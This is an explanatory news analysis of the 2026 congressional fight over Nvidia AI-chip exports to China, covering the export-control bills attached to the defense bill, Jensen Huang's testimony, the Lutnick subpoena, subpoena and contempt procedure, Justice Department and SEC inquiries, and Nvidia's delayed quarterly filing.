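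For many supporters that is the purpose, given Trump's reversals on the H20 and the H200. Congress has the constitutional power to regulate foreign trade and delegated export licensing to the executive by statute, so it can take some of that power back. Whether it should depends on how one weighs the risk of a president making a bad deal against the value of being able to use export controls in negotiations.

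### The defense bill and the White House

Few bills become law on their own, so sponsors of controversial ones try to attach them to legislation that Congress must pass. In July 2026, AI Overwatch, MATCH and Chip Security were included in the manager's amendment to the Senate's fiscal 2027 defense bill, the Office of Senator Jim Banks (2026) announced. A manager's amendment is a package of changes that the senators in charge of a bill propose together. The amendment did not include RASA.

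The House passed its defense bill on 22 July, according to Ripon Advance's *LaHood's priorities included in House-approved 2027 NDAA* (2026). The Senate did not pass its version, and its leaders withdrew the motion to begin debate on 23 July (BillTrack50, 2026). In mid-October, *Important Asia Provisions in the House and Senate 2027 National Defense Authorization* (Cooper and Burke, 2026) still compared the House bill with a Senate committee's draft. Leaders of the two chambers have been negotiating a final text since.

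The scandal over Alice Huang helped the measures. On 10 November Chuck Schumer, the Senate Democratic leader, called for all three to pass, according to IANS's *US senators push tougher China AI chip curbs* (2026). Two days later House Speaker Mike Johnson, a Republican, said he favoured limiting China's access to the chips and saw "a developing consensus in Congress", but he did not commit to a particular bill. Mollenkamp (2026), in *Calls for Nvidia probes, new chip export limits intensify*, reported the same day that the Senate package would ban exports of certain very powerful chips and require a way to verify whether others had been diverted.

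Scott, the Banking Committee's chairman, first signalled his support for the chip bills on the morning of the hearing, according to Political Wire's *Tim Scott Endorses Chip Measures for Defense Bill* (2026), which quotes Politico. Faisal calls him the last lawmaker whose approval the negotiators needed. The most important decision about the bills therefore came before Huang testified to the committee, so his testimony there could not have influenced it, though his evidence to the House two days earlier may have.

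Warren, who backs all three bills, summarised them as "Don't send chips to China, don't send equipment to make those chips", along with tagging every chip that leaves the country. Her summary is stricter than the bills, since AI Overwatch would still allow H200 sales after the strategy and the certifications, and MATCH would now allow licensed servicing.

The Blackwell ban has also become less strict. Faisal reports that it would last for at least 18 months. The Senate's April text has no end date, but it lets BIS change the thresholds starting 24 months after the strategy, if a majority of the agencies that review export licences agree. The 18 months may be a shorter version of that delay or a separate time limit. Either way, Trump, whose term ends in January 2029, could regain the power to approve Blackwell sales before he leaves office.

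| Bill | Votes so far | Position in early December 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| AI Overwatch Act | House committee, 42 to 2 | Agreed for the defense bill, with an 18-month minimum Blackwell ban |
| Chip Security Act | House committee, unanimous | Agreed for the defense bill |
| MATCH Act | Approved by House committee | Agreed for the defense bill, with softer servicing rules |
| RASA | House, 369 to 22 | Waiting in the Senate; related wording is in AI Overwatch |

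On 4 December, the day after the hearing, the negotiators had not yet released the final text, which Bloomberg expected within days. The chip measures could still fail despite the leaders' agreement. GAIN AI won a Senate vote in 2025, which none of these bills has done, and negotiators still dropped it in the final weeks. The House version also includes the SAVE America Act, which concerns proof of citizenship for voters, and Democrats who want the chip measures may refuse to vote for a package that contains it.

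The White House's position has been unclear. It helped Nvidia oppose GAIN AI in 2025. In January 2026 David Sacks, then Trump's adviser on AI, endorsed a social media post that described AI Overwatch as an attempt to undermine the president's authority. By November the White House was declining to comment on the measures. Chris MacKenzie of Americans for Responsible Innovation, which supports them, told Reuters that the White House was the remaining hurdle but that siding with Nvidia would now be "costly". The administration issued its own rule on remote access nine days later, which suggests that it had begun to move in the same direction as Congress, or at least wanted to act first.

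Darrell West of the Brookings Institution told Marketplace's *Could Nvidia's scandals lead Congress to rein in chip sales?* (2026) that Trump will have to sign "almost anything" in the bill because he wants the defense money, including funds for the war with Iran. Brendan Steinhauser, who runs the advocacy group Alliance for Secure AI, gave at least a couple of the measures up to a 65 per cent chance of passing. He expected a trade in which Trump got Huang back at Nvidia and Congress got more control over chips.

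West's point is strong, but it doesn't always hold. Trump vetoed the defense bill in December 2020 over other provisions, and Congress overrode him within ten days. It might do so again. Talking Points Memo's *Why Republicans Joining Dems in Pledges to Go After Chip Export Controls* describes the majority for tighter controls as "possibly" veto-proof. RASA's 369 votes were far more than two-thirds of the House, but members voted before any public opposition from the president, and some Republicans would probably hesitate to override his veto.

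If the chip measures drop out again, all four bills expire when this Congress ends on 3 January, and their sponsors will have to reintroduce them in the next one, which would probably be easier to persuade. Control of Congress changes hands then, and in November Kevin Cramer, a North Dakota Republican on the Banking Committee, was already referring to "Chairman Elizabeth Warren". He said that even if his own party lost interest under pressure from Trump, she and several of the committee's Republicans were going to "put the screws to these people".

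## The investigations that follow the hearing

Scott warned Huang at the start of the hearing that his testimony would not end the matter. According to Hendrix's transcript, Scott said he would demand that Nvidia keep all records related to the inquiry, "no matter how tangential" the company thinks they are. Members of both chambers have taken or threatened several other steps.

| Step | Who can order it | Position on 8 December |
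|---|---|---|
| Nvidia preserves its records | Scott, as chairman | He announced the demand on 3 December |
| Lutnick testifies to the Senate | Scott, who no longer needs another vote | Lutnick has agreed to appear on 17 December |
| Nvidia's directors testify | The Banking Committee, by majority vote | Scott and Warren are open to it, but nobody has issued a subpoena |
| Jeffrey Kessler, the head of BIS, testifies to the House | A House committee, usually through its chairman | Mast says members have questions for him |

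A preservation demand has little legal force of its own, but corruptly destroying records to obstruct a congressional inquiry is a crime. Huang has testified that he routinely deletes his messages. The demand would make it hard for him to defend deleting messages about Megaspeed now as routine, but it cannot recover any he deleted earlier. Mollman reports that Huang promised to cooperate with government inquiries and to share what Nvidia learns about possible diversion.

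### Lutnick's appearance

Lutnick was originally expected to appear on 10 December but backed out. Scott then suggested that he might subpoena Lutnick, according to ABC News' *GOP Senate chair floats subpoena after Lutnick backs out of appearance* (2026). On 2 December the committee arranged a sworn, transcribed interview for the 17th, Stanciuc (2026) reports in *Lutnick looks forward to ‘clearing the air’ on Nvidia on 17 December*. By that night the interview had become a public hearing. Lutnick wrote on X, "I have nothing to hide," quoted by Shalev (2026) in *Lutnick Must Answer for Nvidia*.

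Before Huang's hearing ended, Thom Tillis, Republican of North Carolina, asked the committee to subpoena Lutnick because he did not trust Lutnick's promise to appear. Bernie Moreno, Republican of Ohio, objected that Tillis was describing the motion as a fallback in case Lutnick stayed away, when it ordered him to attend on a date he had already accepted. Leeman (2026) records the argument in *Thom Tillis and Bernie Moreno Duke It Out During Hearing*. Moreno added that he would support holding Lutnick in contempt if he did not come.

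The motion passed by voice vote with no audible opposition. If Lutnick fails to appear, Scott can issue the subpoena without returning to the committee, according to *Senate panel authorizes Lutnick subpoena if he skips hearing* (Lotz and Pantazi, 2026). That could save time, since the committee might struggle to gather enough members for a vote just before Christmas. Scott has not sent a subpoena. Trump said he didn't know why the senators needed one when Lutnick had agreed to come, according to Political Wire's *Trump Says It’s ‘Insulting’ Lutnick Was Sent Subpoena* (2026). He also said, "Let them issue the subpoena."

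Senators will probably ask Lutnick first why Commerce took so long to blacklist Megaspeed. Bessent has said that the Treasury, State and Defense departments had urged the listing for months. Stephen Wilcox, a former BIS official, said it would be unusual for Commerce to disregard such advice (Mollman 2026, *Howard Lutnick's Nvidia testimony*). Tom Cotton, the Republican chairman of the Senate Intelligence Committee, said something had gone "badly wrong" at Commerce.

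Lotz and Pantazi report that Lutnick also received a highly classified memo about Huang's relationship with Alice Huang. If he received it before BIS approved the H200 sales, senators will want to know whether he told the officials handling the licences.

Accounts of how Nvidia approached the investigators also conflict. Teter testified that Kessler sent him to the enforcement staff, but a Commerce official told Newsweek that Kessler had not "explicitly" authorised the contact beforehand. On 19 November, House Democrats Gregory Meeks and Sydney Kamlager-Dove wrote to Lutnick to ask whether Nvidia had received any confidential information about the case and whether he had discussed Megaspeed with the company.

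He may refuse to answer some of this in public because the memo is classified and officials commonly decline to discuss ongoing criminal investigations. A public hearing will therefore be a better place to examine his explanation for the delay than to establish what he knew about Alice Huang.

### How a committee compels testimony

The Senate's standing rules let its committees subpoena witnesses and documents. Either the committee votes to issue a subpoena, or its rules let the chairman issue one under certain conditions. The chairman signs it, and a marshal or staff member delivers it to the witness or, often, to a lawyer who accepts it on the witness's behalf. Most disputes end at this point because the two sides agree on a date and a list of topics.

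If the witness still refuses, the committee can vote to recommend that the full Senate hold him in contempt. The resolution needs a simple majority to pass, but opponents can usually filibuster it, and ending the debate takes 60 votes. If it passes, the Senate's presiding officer refers the case to the US attorney for the District of Columbia. The maximum sentence for contempt of Congress is a year in prison.

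Congress cannot prosecute anyone, so the referral depends on the Justice Department. Under the contempt statute, the US attorney has a "duty" to take the case to a grand jury, but the department has long maintained that prosecutors may decline. Since 1984 it has also held that they should not charge an official who withholds information because the president has claimed executive privilege. In 2019 the House held Wilbur Ross, Trump's first Commerce Secretary, in contempt over documents about the census, and the department refused to prosecute him.

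Private citizens have less protection. Under President Biden, the Justice Department prosecuted two former Trump advisers, Steve Bannon and Peter Navarro, for defying House subpoenas, and each served four months in prison. It declined to charge two other former aides, Mark Meadows and Dan Scavino, so even an administration of the other party does not prosecute every case Congress refers.

The Senate can also ask a federal court to order a witness to testify. A witness who disobeys the order can be fined or jailed until he complies, so this is more useful than prosecution for getting answers. The Senate does not need the Justice Department's help, but the law does not cover an executive official who refuses by claiming a privilege the administration has authorised.

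The committee therefore has more power over Nvidia's directors than over Lutnick. Mollman and Feldman report that Ricketts wanted subpoenas to find out what the directors had known about Huang's relationships and his departure and return. The directors could resist some questions by citing attorney-client privilege. Congress does not consider itself bound by that privilege, though committees often respect it.

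Any witness can also refuse to give answers that might incriminate him. A committee can compel him to answer if it votes by two-thirds to seek immunity for him, which prevents prosecutors from using his testimony against him. Congress did this for Oliver North during the Iran-Contra affair, and an appeals court later set aside his convictions because the testimony might have influenced witnesses at his trial. Senators who want someone at Nvidia charged would have good reason not to offer immunity.

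### What changes in January

The new Congress begins on 3 January 2027, 17 days after Lutnick's hearing. Democrats won both chambers in the midterm elections, which *Nvidia spy drama sparks second stock market shock in a week* (Rahman, 2026) calls a "huge victory". If Lutnick did not attend on 17 December, Scott could subpoena him the same day, but the Senate would have little chance of finishing a contempt case before 3 January.

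House subpoenas lapse when a Congress ends, because every seat is up for election and the new House has to re-create its committees. The select committee on China will end unless the new House renews it. The Senate regards itself as a continuing body, since only about a third of its members face election at one time. Its subpoenas do not automatically lapse. The published transcripts of Huang's and Teter's testimony remain available to both chambers.

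By custom, Warren would succeed Scott as chair of the Banking Committee, and Meeks would succeed Mast at House Foreign Affairs. Warren would choose hearing topics and could win subpoena votes with Democrats alone. She and Meeks would probably give the White House's request for ballroom money more attention than the Republican chairmen have. Tillis, who pushed for the Lutnick subpoena, leaves the Senate in January because he did not run again.

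Chris Van Hollen is in line to chair the Senate subcommittee that oversees Commerce's budget, and he has said he is prepared to withhold money from the department. Withholding money would not require prosecutors or courts, but a broad cut would probably reach BIS and weaken the enforcement that Van Hollen wants. Congress could instead withhold money from Lutnick's own office.

Other lawmakers have suggested taking export controls away from Lutnick or removing him from office. Taking the controls away would probably require a law that Trump signs or that Congress passes over his veto. Removing Lutnick by impeachment would take a two-thirds vote in the Senate. Trump could dismiss him at any time, but a White House official told Newsweek on 7 December that the president "maintains complete confidence in the secretary".

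### The Justice Department and other agencies

Federal prosecutors have subpoenaed Nvidia as a witness. AsiaOne's *US DOJ sends subpoenas to Nvidia for help in chip smuggling probes* (2026), a Reuters report, cites a person familiar with the matter who says the company is not the focus. Bloomberg reports that prosecutors want information about the Super Micro case and Megaspeed. Super Micro says Megaspeed has never been its customer, so the two probably involve separate supply chains.

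Attorney General Todd Blanche told Fox News on 2 December that Nvidia was cooperating and was "not a target of an investigation". The Justice Department's manual defines a target as someone prosecutors have substantial evidence against and will probably charge. A company that is not a target can still be a "subject", meaning its conduct is within the scope of the investigation. Either status can change as prosecutors read the documents.

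A few days later, Blanche went further and said the department had found no evidence of a crime, though its investigations were continuing, according to EconoTimes' *Nvidia Shares Briefly Fall 8.82% as Gasparino Mocks Trump’s Defense* (2026). He presumably meant a crime by Huang or Nvidia, since his department is already prosecuting other people for smuggling chips. His statement helps Huang, but it is awkward for a prosecutor to announce this while still collecting evidence. Blanche was also Trump's personal defence lawyer before he joined the government, so Democrats are unlikely to accept his word as final.

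The sums at issue may be larger than earlier estimates suggested. Reuters reported on 1 December that Megaspeed had recorded $13.3 billion in contracts for Nvidia hardware that the United States restricts for China. Bloomberg had estimated the company's imports at $4.6 billion or more. Some of the contracts may have been for chips that never arrived, and the total may include servers, networking equipment or later orders. Prosecutors could compare the contracts with delivery records to see how much hardware they have to trace.

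The Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), which polices what companies tell investors, has its own inquiry. Its staff are looking at possible accounting issues, according to Reuters. *Nvidia plunges 14% amid SEC probe* (Ma, 2026), a story in the Chinese state newspaper Global Times, relayed the Reuters report. Reuters could not establish which issues the staff are examining or when the inquiry began. Many SEC inquiries close without any charge.

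BIS added Megaspeed and six other Asian companies to the Entity List the day Nvidia announced Huang's return. It can add more companies without going to court, and could do so quickly if Megaspeed's affiliates are found to have kept buying. Singapore is continuing its own investigation. Its police can question people and search premises there, which American agents cannot do on their own authority.

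### The penalties

Under the Export Control Reform Act, a wilful violation can bring a fine of up to $1 million and, for an individual, up to 20 years in prison. Each illegal shipment can count as a separate violation. In a civil case, BIS can fine a company about $375,000 per violation or twice the value of the transaction, whichever is greater. For a company of Nvidia's size, the second figure matters more, because $1 billion of illegal sales could lead to a $2 billion fine.

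Actual fines have been much lower. In 2023 the disk-drive maker Seagate agreed to pay $300 million for selling Huawei about $1.1 billion of drives without licences, the largest civil penalty BIS had imposed without other agencies. BIS can also bar a company from exporting. This would hurt Nvidia far more than a fine, but it would also cut off American allies and cloud companies that depend on its chips, so BIS would be very reluctant to do it.

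### Nvidia's late report and the market's reaction

After the hearing, Nvidia issued a statement defending Huang's testimony as evidence of its commitment to national security. The next day it told the SEC that it could not file its quarterly report on time. *Nvidia material weaknesses delay its 10-Q as board probe reaches Puri* (Dina, 2026) quotes the company's admission that "senior management failed to set an appropriate tone at the top". Nvidia also said in the notice that senior managers did not report their relationships as company policy requires.

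Nvidia called these failures a material weakness, which means a flaw in a company's internal checks serious enough that a significant accounting error could go unnoticed, whether or not one has occurred. Nvidia said it had found no misstatement in its past accounts, but it withdrew its earlier assurance that the checks worked and told investors not to rely on its auditor's assurance either. It reached that conclusion on the day Huang testified, according to Inquisitr's *Nvidia delays quarterly report over Jensen Huang probe, shares fall 7.8%* (2026).

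The board's investigation began with Alice Huang, but the notice shows that it has widened. The lawyers are now also examining Huang's relationships with employees, possible breaches of export rules, and a relationship between Ajay "Jay" Puri, Nvidia's former head of sales, and a former Super Micro sales leader. Puri was one of the executives who met Alice Huang to discuss Singapore's investigation. Nvidia is separately re-examining certain shipments of controlled products in Taiwan, where prosecutors have charged one of its managers.

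Huang testified that he believed Nvidia had obeyed the export rules, but the next day the company told its investors that it was still checking. The lawyers may still confirm his belief.

The delay may be short, since Nvidia planned to file within the five-day extension. Gil Luria, an analyst at DA Davidson, thought the company probably needed time to add disclosures arising from Huang's testimony. *Nvidia misses SEC filing deadline* (Combs, 2026) also reports that the testimony was a factor. Luria said investors would worry more if Nvidia had to correct earlier results. Nvidia had to do so after it last missed a quarterly deadline, in 2006, when it was reviewing its stock options.

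Investors seemed to mind the late report more than the hearing. Nvidia's shares fell more than 4 per cent early on 3 December, according to Hindustan Times' *Nvidia stock falls over 4% as Jensen Huang faces Congress testimony* (2026). They recovered most of the loss while Huang was testifying, according to Euronews' *What’s next for Nvidia after Jensen Huang’s Senate grilling?* (2026), but fell 7.8 per cent the next day. At noon on 7 December they stood at $130.96. In two weeks they had lost most of the gain from Huang's reinstatement by the board and were only about 4 per cent above their price just before it.

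Trump has continued to defend Huang. During the hearing, Trump attacked Warren's questioning on Truth Social, complaining of "anger and vitriol" (DeFrank, 2026, *Trump Attacks Elizabeth Warren Over Her Interrogation of Jensen Huang*).

### How long the scrutiny could last

Congress is likely to pursue the matter well into 2027. Democrats will control the committees, and many Republicans have been willing to defy Trump over it, which they seldom do. New evidence should also keep arriving from the board's lawyers, the shareholder lawsuits and the Super Micro trial planned for March.

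But the agreement between the parties may not survive the change of control. If Warren concentrates on Trump's fundraising, a subject Republicans have mostly avoided, they may start to treat the inquiry as an attack on their own side. Some members may also feel they have done enough if the chip bills pass.

Trump has more power over the criminal cases. He could pardon Huang, or Blanche could close the investigations. A pardon would not stop Congress, and it would make it harder for Huang to refuse to answer questions by claiming that he might incriminate himself. If Blanche closed the investigations instead, a later administration could reopen them. Prosecutors generally have five years to bring export charges, so they could charge a crime committed in the second half of 2025 until the second half of 2030, more than a year after Trump's term ends.
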